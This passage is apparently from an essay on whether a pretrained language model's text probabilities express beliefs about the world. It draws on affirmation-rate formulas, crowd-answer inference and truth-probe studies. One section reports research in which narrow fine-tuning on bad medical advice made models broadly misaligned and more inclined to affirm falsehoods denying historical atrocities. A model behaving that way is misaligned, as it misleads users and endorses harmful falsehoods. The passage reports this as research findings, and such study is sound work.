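If people always affirmed truths and never affirmed falsehoods, $r$ would be 1, $f$ would be 0, and $m$ would equal $t$. Otherwise, $m$ and $t$ agree only by coincidence, and very different opinions about the world can lead to the same text probability.

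| The predictor's opinion | $t$ | $r$ | $f$ | Text probability $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly sure the claim is false | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.313 |
| In real doubt | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.313 |
| Nearly sure the claim is true | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.313 |

The Great Wall figure of about 0.31 could come from a predictor who is nearly sure the claim is false but knows that many people repeat it, or from one who has no idea about the Wall but trusts people to get such things right. A predictor who is nearly sure some other claim is true could give the same figure for it if most people reject it.

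Anyone who knows $r$ and $f$ can solve for the predictor's opinion:

$$t = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

The resulting $t$ depends heavily on $f$. With $r$ at 0.95 and $m$ at 0.313, an $f$ of 0.30 gives a $t$ of 0.02, while an $f$ of 0.25 gives 0.09. If $f$ is 0.30, the text probability cannot fall below 0.30, even for a predictor certain that the claim is false.

Jokes, fiction, lies and mistakes affect $r$ and $f$ differently. As an invented example, suppose that careful writers affirm a claim 98% of the time if it is true and 2% of the time if it is false, and that other people then replace a fifth of those writers.

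| Who replaces a fifth of the careful writers | They affirm if true | They affirm if false | New $r$ | New $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Novelists | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Trolls who like the wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Liars who profit from a "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Honest believers in a popular error | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.20 |

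A novelist's characters answer as the plot requires, so fiction pulls $r$ and $f$ towards each other. Trolls narrow the gap further because they are more likely to say "yes" when the claim is false than when it is true. If trolls wrote most of the text, a "yes" would be evidence against the claim. Liars with something to sell, such as a dealer who calls every car reliable, mostly raise $f$.

Honest error also mostly raises $f$, and it is the hardest of the four to correct for. Novelists and trolls probably behave similarly across factual questions, so someone could estimate their effect from questions with known answers. Honest error varies more. Many people believe that the Wall is visible from the Moon, while hardly anyone believes that it is in Peru, though both claims are false. Finding the right $f$ for each requires knowing what people mistakenly believe. Silence also distorts the rates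 when nobody has asked a question, because people rarely state the obvious, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes.

### What writers know and what they choose to write

Wagner and Abend (ICML, a machine-learning conference, 2026) explain the gap by describing how a writer produces a text. The writer observes the world, forms beliefs, and decides what to write based on those beliefs and some general goals. A text probability can match the probability of an event only if the writer's beliefs closely match the world and the text closely reflects those beliefs. They work through three cases involving the toss of a coin that may be biased. In one, the only problem is surface-form competition, in which strings such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on heads" compete for probability for reasons unrelated to the coin.

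If the writer saw the coin land and always reports the result, then $r = 1$, $f = 0$, and the text probability of "heads" equals the probability of heads. Wagner and Abend list three ways this equality can fail: the writer may think the outcome too obvious to mention, may be deceiving the reader, or may not have seen the outcome clearly.

Suppose writers have to guess the result of a coin toss, and they all know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A writer who wants to be right should always guess heads, so the text probability of "heads" is 1. For it to be 0.6, the writers would have to guess heads at random 60% of the time, and then each would be right only 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$). Wagner and Abend conclude that text probability matches true probability only if the writer's estimate matches the true probability of the event (correct belief) and the writer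 gives each answer as often as he or she thinks it is true (faithful reporting). Trolls and liars break the second condition, and so does an honest, well-informed person who gives a best guess.

Guesses about a coin that nobody has seen cannot depend on how it landed, so $r$ and $f$ are equal and $t$ drops out of the text probability. In the crowd of sensible guessers, both rates are 1. A reader can still learn from their answers that the coin favours heads, but not by how much.

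For whole populations, Wagner and Abend use the question of whether the Earth is flat or round. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. They contrast it with a model that always answers that most people believe the Earth is round, but a fair number believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence.

They make two complaints about the 80/10/10 model. The first is that about one in ten users will get a confident assertion that the Earth is flat, with no sign that other opinions exist. The second, which bears directly on credence, is that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% just because 10% of people believe in it. Raw text is also a poor measure of that 10%, because a web corpus lacks the correction that surveys make for who answers. Wagner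 and Abend find the same confusion in research on labelled data, where some researchers count a model as calibrated if its probabilities match the proportions of annotators who chose each label, although this only shows that it predicts the annotators correctly, and they may be wrong.

A base model that matches the 10% is doing well as a predictor of text, since log loss rewards the match, but it is a mistake to take the 10% for the model's opinion about the Earth.

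Wagner and Abend propose having models state probabilities, which they call second-order prediction. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads has to write "heads" to be as accurate as possible about a single toss, but can write "60%" if the aim is to be accurate about the chance. Accuracy and faithful reporting then no longer conflict, though accuracy still requires a correct belief. They accept that the probabilities current models state are often poorly calibrated, though better than those read from tokens, and suggest that models could reason their way to an estimate, for instance by building an explicit statistical model of the problem. They think better training can fix the remaining errors, whereas a model trained to match text has to reproduce the text's biases.

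Their argument is convincing for chatbots but less so for base models, whose stated probabilities are still only what some author might write. Wagner and Abend recognize that the method needs extensive further training in practice.

### Reading a sentence and learning a fact

The difference between text and truth also shows in how predictions change. Suppose flat-Earth authors write a tenth of the text on the Earth's shape and always answer yes to "Is the Earth flat?", while everybody else answers no. Suppose also that flat-Earth authors open a fifth of their documents with "The Earth is flat", and other authors open one in a thousand with it, as a joke or a quotation. If a document opens with that sentence, the probability that a flat-Earth author wrote it rises from 10% to about 96% by Bayes' rule, and the text probability of "yes" rises with it.

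The predictor has learned a lot about the writer but almost nothing about the Earth, because anyone who has read much of the web would expect flat-Earth pages to exist on a round planet. In the formula, $t$ stays near zero while $f$, the rate at which the writer of this document affirms the falsehood, rises from 0.10 to 0.96. Learning that the Earth is flat would move $t$ to 1 and would also change what pilots, astronomers and map-makers write. Either change raises the probability of "yes", so that probability alone cannot show which one has happened.

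Writing "It is an established fact that the Earth is flat" does not solve the problem, because flat-Earth authors are the most likely to write that sentence. A context can contain only what somebody might have written. If the assent ratio were a credence about the Earth, a model would have to become nearly certain that the Earth is flat after reading one flat-Earth pamphlet, which is a poor way to treat evidence. The same jump is correct if the ratio is a prediction about the pamphlet's author.

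For many sentences the two kinds of update are close. An entry of "rain, 4 mm" in a weather station's log is good evidence of rain because people who keep such logs rarely make up entries. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the difference is exact. A language model has to judge whether a coloured chip came from a red urn or a blue one, relying partly on a simulated reporter who draws another chip and announces its colour. The reporter tells the truth 80% of the time, but the model is not given this figure.

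Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn are red and 30% of those in the blue urn are, and that both urns are equally likely at the start. Seeing a red chip raises the probability of the red urn to 0.70. Hearing the reporter, who is right 80% of the time, announce a red chip raises it only to 0.62, because the probability of that announcement is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$ if the urn is red and 0.38 if it is blue. The report is as strong as seeing the chip only if the reporter never gets the colour wrong. How much weaker it is depends on how far one trusts the reporter, and a text predictor has to adjust for this separately for every kind of author.

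### A credence about writing

A defender of the credence view can accept all of this and reply that what the next author will write is itself a matter of fact. A model can be more or less sure that the answer will be "yes", and by the scoring argument, training pushes its probability towards the right value. On this reply, 0.31 is a real credence, and critics have mistaken what it is about.

The reply is sound, and it is compatible with Shanahan's concession about knowing which words follow which. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he also says that readers were wrong to take his original paper as reductionist.

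But accepting this reply means giving up most of what made the view interesting. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if the next person to answer says that the Wall is visible from the Moon, and another pays a dollar if the Wall is visible from the Moon. The first ticket is fairly priced at 31 cents. The second is worth nothing, but somebody whose credence in the claim itself was 0.31 would pay up to 31 cents for it and lose the money every time. Since 0.31 is right for the first bet and badly wrong for the second, it is a credence about people's answers.

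Reading the number as a prediction of how people respond removes one difficulty. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.11 after "Is the Earth flat?" and 0.95 after "Is the Earth round?" These probabilities are incoherent as credences, because they add up to more than 1 and the two claims cannot both be true. They can still both be right as predictions of how people answer, because people who dislike contradicting a questioner will say yes to either question. On this reading, the assent ratio of Hofweber and colleagues applies to the proposition that a person who answers the question agrees, rather than to the claim in the question.

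### What good prediction requires

Another reply is that predicting text well requires knowing about the things it describes. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that training models on human writing does not limit them to the writers' abilities. He imagines an online list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the rest of the line, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper or the text of a news story means predicting what caused the words, such as the outcome of an experiment or the events of that day.

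In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter called it a type error to compare the difficulty of predicting text with the difficulty of being human. The commenter argued that human brains also try to predict what they will sense, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to rebut the claim that imitating human text cannot teach abilities humans lack. Another objection was that what would minimize the loss in principle reveals little about what a particular network learns. That is fair, but the question here requires only the modest conclusion that training rewards some knowledge of the world.

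The formula shows roughly how much knowing the truth helps a predictor. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false as far as the predictor knows, and that writers affirm it 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A predictor that doesn't know the truth does best by giving the affirmation a probability of 0.5, for an expected log loss of 0.69. One that knows the truth can lower the loss to 0.20. Now suppose that writers affirm the claim 35% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Knowing the truth then lowers the expected loss only from 0.6306 to 0.6292. Training therefore rewards knowledge strongly where what writers affirm depends heavily on the truth, and hardly at all where it doesn't, though a model can learn from astronomers that the Wall is invisible and use this wherever it helps.

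Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who dismiss AI as mere next-token prediction confuse levels of description. At the level where a model predicts tokens, a human brain predicts the next piece of sense data, and people do not conclude that humans know nothing about the world. This is a good reply to the claim that a text predictor cannot have knowledge, but it does not show that the predictions themselves are beliefs about the Wall. Sight can mislead, but people also write jokes and repeat things they read in magazines, so a prediction of what someone will write is usually much weaker evidence of what is there than a prediction of what someone will see.

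Yudkowsky's argument counts against reading the average as the model's opinion. He points out that models learn to predict human errors, which is different from making them. He imagines an actress who knows a person well enough to predict their mistakes and reproduce them on stage. Nobody would conclude that she is as error-prone as her character. Similarly, a model that knew the Wall is invisible, and knew how often people get this wrong, would still have to give "yes" a probability of 0.31. If the model has an opinion about the Wall, this is a reason to look for it elsewhere.

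### Many answers to one question

A single next-token probability is a very small part of what a base model predicts. The model also gives probabilities to whole passages, and these probabilities contain information that no single answer does. Merrill and colleagues prove one such result for speakers who pick what to say at random from the sentences they believe. After saying "John has at least two cats", such a speaker is as likely to say "John has at least one cat" as to repeat the original sentence, because everyone who believes John has at least two cats also believes he has at least one. If the second sentence did not follow from the first, some of these speakers would not believe it, and its probability would be lower. So comparing the probabilities of two-sentence texts shows which sentences follow from which.

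Merrill and colleagues prove a similar result for more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. This result requires the probability of someone writing the same sentence twice in a row. Real authors do this so rarely that Merrill and colleagues doubt current models estimate the probability well. Their simpler speakers need to be sincere but not correct, and the researchers note in passing that such speakers can say things that are objectively false. So the method would show that a flat Earth is not a sphere, regardless of the Earth's actual shape.

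Could the same approach reveal $t$? No published source seems to argue that it could, so the case for it has to be reasoned out from the formula. Imagine a web page on which many strangers answer one yes-or-no question without seeing each other's answers, and a model that predicts the whole page. If the claim is true, each stranger affirms it with probability $r$, and if it is false, with probability $f$. The predictor that is nearly sure the claim is false and the one in real doubt both give the first "yes" a probability of 0.313. But the probability that two strangers both say yes is

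$$m_2 = t\,r^2 + (1-t)\,f^2$$

which is 0.106 for the nearly sure predictor and 0.272 for the doubtful one. After a single "yes", the nearly sure predictor raises its probability for the next only to 0.34, since it already knew that many people are mistaken. The doubtful one raises it to 0.87, because it takes the answer as news about the world. Over a hundred strangers the contrast is plain. The nearly sure predictor expects about 30 to say yes. The doubtful one expects either about 4 or about 95, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the 0.30 is its $t$.

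Three strangers are in theory enough. Let $m_3$ be the probability that all three say yes. Then $r$ and $f$ are the two solutions for $z$ of

$$z^2 - a z + b = 0, \qquad a = \frac{m_3 - m\,m_2}{m_2 - m^2}, \qquad b = a\,m - m_2$$

and $t$ follows from the earlier formula. For the nearly sure predictor $m_3$ is 0.0436, which makes $a$ equal to 1.25 and $b$ equal to 0.285, and the solutions are 0.95 and 0.30. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, give a theorem with the same mathematics for a different purpose, estimating the error rates of language models that grade the same items several times.

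The equation does not show which solution is $r$ and which is $f$. A $t$ of 0.02 with rates of 0.95 and 0.30 predicts the same pages as a $t$ of 0.98 with the rates swapped. Zhang and Martinez resolve this by assuming that raters accept true items more often than false ones. For authors, this means assuming that more people would call the Wall visible if it were visible than if it were not, which seems safe and does not require the majority to be right. But this assumption about how writing relates to truth has to come from outside the predictions.

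The method also needs the strangers to be independent. If they all copied the same website, the second and third answers would add nothing, and every page would give only the single probability $m$. Zhang and Martinez prove this for the extreme case. Their data consist of 52,500 judgments from seven language models. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten ratings of an item carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Answers from people who got their facts from the same few sources are similarly dependent on one another.

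A worse problem is that the truth of the claim is not the only shared influence on what strangers write on one page. Suppose a predictor is certain the Wall is invisible but does not know where the page comes from. It gives a probability of 0.70 that the page is from an astronomy forum, where 4% say yes, and 0.30 that it is from a class of small children, where 95% do. Its predictions for every possible page are identical to those of the predictor in real doubt about the Wall. The calculation would give it a $t$ of 0.30, although its real $t$ is 0. Naming the forum in the context removes this particular uncertainty, but the answers could always share some other influence, such as a television programme that everyone watched the night before.

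*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to this reply in print. It trains a model on pairs of independent responses to the same question, giving the model one response as input when it predicts the other. If the model already has the right distribution of responses to that question, the extra input doesn't improve its prediction, so the amount of improvement measures the model's uncertainty about how people respond. For a "yes", the measure is the probability of "yes" times the amount by which being given one "yes" raises the probability of another. This equals $m_2 - m^2$, which is 0.008 for the nearly sure predictor and 0.174 for the doubtful one. But the measure covers only uncertainty about the responses, so a model that is certain, and correct, that exactly 31% of people say yes scores zero whether those people are right or wrong.

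This is likely the case for a well-worn topic like the Great Wall. A model trained on thousands of answers has learned the rate and will predict about 31 in a hundred, whatever its credence that the Wall is visible from the Moon. The predicted pages are the same whether that rate is an $f$ with $t$ at 0 or an $r$ with $t$ at 1. Joint predictions can reveal doubt about the world only where the model has not yet learned how people answer, as with an event too recent for its training data. They also depend on suitable training text. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on one answer per question cannot separate its own ignorance from variety among the answers. The web has pages with many answers to one question, but on most of them people have read the earlier replies before answering.

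Someone with a theory of how people answer can infer more from the answers than their shares. If errors are independent and 60% of people give the right answer, a majority of 101 people is right about 98% of the time. Wagner and Abend use such a case to show that the share of people who give an answer can also be too low as a probability that it is correct. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives a method for questions that the majority gets wrong. Each person answers and predicts how others will answer, and the method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates this with the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will say yes. If 65% say yes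 but people predict on average that 75% will, the method picks "no", which is correct.

A base model could in principle supply both figures by predicting what people would answer and what they would expect others to answer. To get from 65% and 75% to "no", the user would still have to apply Prelec and colleagues' account of how informed and uninformed people think.

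## Whether a pretrained model has any view of the world apart from its text predictions

If the Great Wall figure of 0.31 is only a prediction of how people answer, a base model could still have its own opinion about the Wall elsewhere in its network, which the average would leave out. Andreas, Hofweber and colleagues, and Shanahan all deny that a base model has such an opinion, but they give different reasons, and different evidence would count against each of them.

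### Authors who disagree

Because the people who write a training corpus have incompatible beliefs, Andreas sees no sense in which one should expect the model as a whole "to encode a belief about any proposition". The model isn't committed to any set of beliefs when it starts a text, and chance partly determines which set it ends up with. Suppose it has produced "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then samples "sentient". To continue well, it now has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say, although such people are presumably rare in the training data.

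He also describes a network in which researchers could locate a simulated opinion. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The activation of a single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was high or low, and the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing that neuron's value. Reviewers of the same product disagree, so the value changes from one review to the next. It represents the attitude of whoever is writing, which doesn't require the network to have its own opinion of the product.

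Andreas's argument shows that a model can predict text from many authors without having a view of its own, but not that real models lack one. In his toy encyclopedia, the same three types of author would write the same articles in the same proportions whether the propositions in set A or set B were true, so no network could learn from the articles which set was right. Real text does depend on the facts, so the fact that the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon is at least somewhat useful for predicting it.

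### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model would have no beliefs even if it contained an accurate picture of the world. Their first point is that carrying information is not enough for belief. People can learn the capital of France from a dictionary, or which animals have passed by from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They therefore reject the easy argument that models have beliefs because they know the capital of France and whoever knows something also believes it.

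They then grant, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states do represent the world. Their reasoning from there has five steps.

1. Kinds of mental state differ in what makes them correct. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if it is false. Someone who believes it has. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief.
2. The internal states of a trained model are correct or defective according to how well they help the model do what its training is for.
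3. Pretraining is for matching the probabilities of text in the data.
4. A state in a base model is therefore defective if it makes the text predictions worse, and it is not defective merely because it is false.
5. So no state in a base model is a belief.

The fourth step applies even to a detailed internal model of the world. Such a model might be true, and that would probably help prediction, but a simpler, false model might sometimes work better. For example, a network that had to predict only stories about sunrises could do very well with a model in which the Sun moves round the Earth, and this argument implies that nothing would be wrong with that network.

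Hofweber and colleagues also conclude that requiring a base model to be consistent would conflict with its task, because it learns from text that is full of contradictions. People, in their view, ought to avoid contradicting themselves because they are trying to represent a world that contains no contradictions.

They make three exceptions. A model may acquire beliefs through further training that rewards truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what its states are for. It may also acquire them through a camera or another connection to perception, or through training on text chosen for being true. They leave open how close a model's link to truth has to be, but concede that none of these links is perfect. Human raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera shows a model only how things look.

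The last exception could in principle cover a base model, since developers now select training text heavily. The classifier that rated web pages for Olmo 3 favoured plain explanations rather than truth as such, so text selected this way would probably not qualify. Hofweber and colleagues require the text to be true by design, and text that merely happens to be true is not enough. Suppose two developers trained identical networks on identical text, but one chose the text for its truth and the other for its style. On their account, only the first network would have beliefs, even though both would behave identically. That distinction is of little use to anyone who attributes beliefs to predict what a model will do.

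### Tracking truth in order to predict text

Shanahan holds that a bare model answers only the question of how a text might continue. He bases his case more on what such a model can do than on what it is for. In passages that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) quote in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, he reserves belief in the fullest sense for things that can distinguish truth from falsehood. He says that a bare model "is not in the business of making judgements", and that whatever mechanisms it uses to predict words cannot themselves be sensitive to whether those words are true. He accepts that it stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but he considers it a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was.

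Levinstein and Herrmann think a model whose only goal is to predict text could still have beliefs as a means to that goal. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still has beliefs about companies because she uses them to make money. Similarly, a network might distinguish true sentences from false ones because doing so helps it predict the next token. They do not claim that models actually do this. They regard the question as largely empirical, because in some settings there is little pressure to track the truth, and in others there is pressure against forming beliefs at all.

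*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. From the network's activations, Li's team could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. This is strong evidence that a model trained only to predict sequences can track something beyond them. It is weaker evidence that a model trained on web text has its own view of the Great Wall. A record of legal Othello moves contains no jokes or popular errors, so a network can hardly predict the moves without tracking the board. Web text contains both, so the best prediction of what comes next often differs from the facts.

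The investor example does not settle whether a state that tracks the truth for the sake of prediction is a belief or only carries information, because nobody doubted that the investor had beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues could say that her belief about a company is defective if it is false, even if she profits from it, and that no state of a base model is defective in this way.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution selects for reproductive success, yet people track the truth, at least in some domains. If every state's standard of correctness came from the goal of the process that produced it, a false belief that helped its owner have more children would be faultless. Hardly anyone accepts that, and the natural way to avoid it is to allow parts of a system to have narrower functions than the whole. A heart contributes to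 reproduction by pumping blood, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective. Similarly, if some state in a base model lowers the log loss by matching the facts, then matching the facts is its function, and it is defective when it fails to match them.

This is a good answer to the second step of Hofweber and colleagues' argument. Their point that false pictures can be useful is not enough to defend that step, because evolution can also favour misperceptions, which people still count as errors. The remaining question is whether base models contain a state that helps prediction by matching the facts. Even if they do, that state may need further features to count as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models do represent the world, but that belief also involves stable dispositions to act, on which they find the evidence inconclusive. A base model's only behaviour is to continue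 text, in whatever character the context suggests.

### Truth probes in base models

Researchers usually look for such a state with a truth probe. They feed a statement to the network and record the activations at its last token in one layer, which form a list of thousands of numbers, $h$. The simplest probes compute

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and the researchers adjust the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $q$ is close to 1 for statements labelled true and close to 0 for statements labelled false. They then try the probe on new statements. If it works, $w$ gives a "truth direction", along which the activations for true and false statements differ.

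*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that four kinds of probe perfectly separated true statements about animals from false ones in a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe had an AUROC of 1.0. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the experimenters replaced the network's parameters with random numbers, the same probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned in pretraining, before anyone rewarded it for being truthful.

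But pretraining also teaches a model which words tend to appear together, as the words in most true statements about animals do. A probe could separate the statements by how likely people are to write them. Levinstein and Herrmann found signs of something like this in another base model, Meta's LLaMA 30B. They trained probes on several subjects and tested them on a subject left out of the training. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81 to 83% of the time. On negated versions of such statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On negated statements about companies, it was between 43 and 56%.

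A score below chance means that the probes often gave negated sentences the verdict that would have been right without the "doesn't". We would expect this if they were responding to the familiar combination of "earth", "orbits" and "sun". Also training them on some negated sentences raised accuracy to only 53–63%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a sentence and its negation get scores that add up to 1 and are far apart. Burns and colleagues had reported that the method was slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which would suggest that models encode truths missing from their answers. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA 30B, it was right 50 to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

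Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's own credence. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can forecast very well by reversing everything his uncle says, but the resulting forecasts are not his uncle's opinions. Training likewise rewards a probe for good probabilities, regardless of what the network itself does with the information.

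*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. The experimenters used a probe to read a probability for each proposition and also measured how stable each belief was. Hofweber and colleagues expect a stronger belief to be harder to give up, but the probability left much of the variation in stability unexplained. This result held with two other kinds of probe, but those two differed more clearly in how closely their probabilities obeyed the laws of probability, so how coherent a model appears depends partly on the probe.

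Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like. Each comes in degrees, and they think none is enough alone. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four. They trained probes on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. To test whether a model uses a representation, they steered the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction and observed what it did.

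| Criterion | What it requires | Mendozza and Søgaard's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together across negations, combinations and rewordings | Moderate |
| Uniformity | One way of reading it works across subjects | Consistent directions if the probe's training data are diverse |
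| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Steering reliably changes behaviour |

Mendozza and Søgaard find the results for single heads particularly encouraging and conclude that these support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts. Their results are better than those Levinstein and Herrmann got in 2023, but coherence, on which the early probes failed badly, is still only moderate.

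These criteria do not easily separate a view of the world from a record of what most people say. Popular opinion covers every subject, and it is accurate on settled, uncontroversial questions, which are the ones researchers can label with confidence. It is also useful for predicting text, so steering along a "most people would say so" direction should change the output too. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed" among the properties that a probe could pick up instead of truth. The best test would use popular errors, such as the one about the Great Wall, where the facts are settled but many writers get them wrong.

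Probe results also depend on whether the prompt asks the model to judge the statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after an instruction to judge whether they are correct. The two sets of directions had little in common, but differently worded instructions gave very similar directions. Probes trained on bare statements did not transfer reliably to statements with instructions, and they did worse with facts than with arithmetic. A model might compute whether a claim is true mainly when the context calls for it, and much of the text a base model processes does not.

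### Models that play historical figures

If a model has a view of its own, that view should stay much the same when the model speaks for different characters. Within a single text, models can keep a character's belief apart from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give the example of a model told that a cup is red but Anna believes it is blue. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked what color the cup really is, though the "real" color here is only what the text says it is.

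In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied claims about the actual world. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play fifteen characters from history, ten of them real people such as Darwin and five typical figures of an era. For each character they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed. One of Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They asked whether playing the character moved such statements towards "true" inside the network.

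They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled its raw score $s(x)$ for each statement $x$:

$$c(x) = \frac{s(x) - \mu_F}{\mu_T - \mu_F}$$

$\mu_F$ is the average score of false statements and $\mu_T$ the average score of true ones, so an ordinary falsehood has a rescaled score of about 0 and an ordinary truth about 1. The lift is the average rescaled score after an intervention minus the average before it. Further training can rotate the truth direction, so the researchers trained a new probe for each altered model. They also attributed false claims to the model, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it maintained them. In another test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the false claim.

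| Training | Lift, Llama | Lift, Qwen | Stands by falsehoods, Llama | Reasons from them, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning, on 300 answers in character | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a more thorough method | +0.12 | +0.09 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the models identified themselves as the character about 98% of the time, but the character's false beliefs moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true. Prompting a model to play the part also had little effect. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training (here on bad medical advice) makes a model broadly misaligned, had a much larger effect.

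The +0.05 and +0.28 figures are not fully comparable because they cover different kinds of statements. The first is for beliefs of the character's era. The second is for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them. Emergent misalignment moved these falsehoods most and barely moved neutral statements. The size of the second figure is also strange if the probe measures a view of the world, because the bad medical advice used in training contains no evidence about history. Either the training damaged the model's view of history without any evidence, or the probe was partly measuring what sort of speaker the model had become.

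Sturgeon and colleagues found some support for the first reading. Statements with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, although the correlation was only 0.21. The direction that separates what a character would believe from what they would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the probe was not just detecting the character's opinions. But the researchers also acknowledge that probes may track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

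Their own figures give some support to this worry. After persona fine-tuning on Llama, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on the probe. That was a rise of 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, whereas an ordinary falsehood scores 0. The probe seems to score claims that intelligent people once made in print as considerably truer than claims that nobody makes.

The experiment therefore separates the probe's reading from what the character says, but not from what authors in general say. A network would show the same small lift if it kept a record of how often writers affirm each claim but didn't use that record when answering as Darwin. The record would be close to the author average. Such a result is evidence against identifying the model's view with its answers in a given role, but that view could still be the author average.

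Both models had also received instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests and usually rewards correct answers. Hofweber and colleagues allow that models trained this way may have beliefs. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the representation such beliefs would use is present before this training. If instruction training only puts that representation to new use, Hofweber and colleagues' position implies that it became a belief only later, perhaps with little change in the network.

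### The average and an opinion behind it

Two predictors can give the next "yes" the same probability and still hold different opinions, as the nearly sure and the doubtful predictor did. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) studies differences of this kind in language models that read sequences generated by hidden states. The experimenters changed the part of a model's internal estimate that has no effect on the next-token distribution. When they made the change in the later half of the network, it carried through to the following layers in every model family they tested except Gemma. A next-token probability therefore doesn't capture everything a model has inferred, but these models had inferred the state of a process that generates text, not a fact about the world.

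If a base model does contain a separate representation of whether claims are true, then the average is not its credence in the claim about the Wall, because that representation is a better candidate. The assent ratio would measure the wrong thing, however carefully someone listed the ways of saying yes. The network would compute the figure of 0.31 from its own estimate of the truth, $t$, and the rates $r$ and $f$ at which writers affirm the claim if it is true and if it is false.

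This suggests a way to distinguish a representation of truth from a record of what people say. Suppose people affirm a claim at a rate $r$ of 0.95 if it is true and $f$ of 0.30 if it is false. If steering the representation raises $t$, the represented probability that the claim is true, from 0.02 to 0.98, the probability of "yes" should rise from 0.31 to 0.94. For a claim with $r$ at 0.35 and $f$ at 0.30, which people affirm at nearly the same rate whether or not it is true, the same steering should raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.35. If the representation instead records how often people say yes, steering should have a large effect on both claims. Showing that steering changes behaviour, as Mendozza and Søgaard did, is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, because behaviour should change somewhat in either case. The test would also need independent estimates of $r$ and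 $f$, which are hard to get for real claims.

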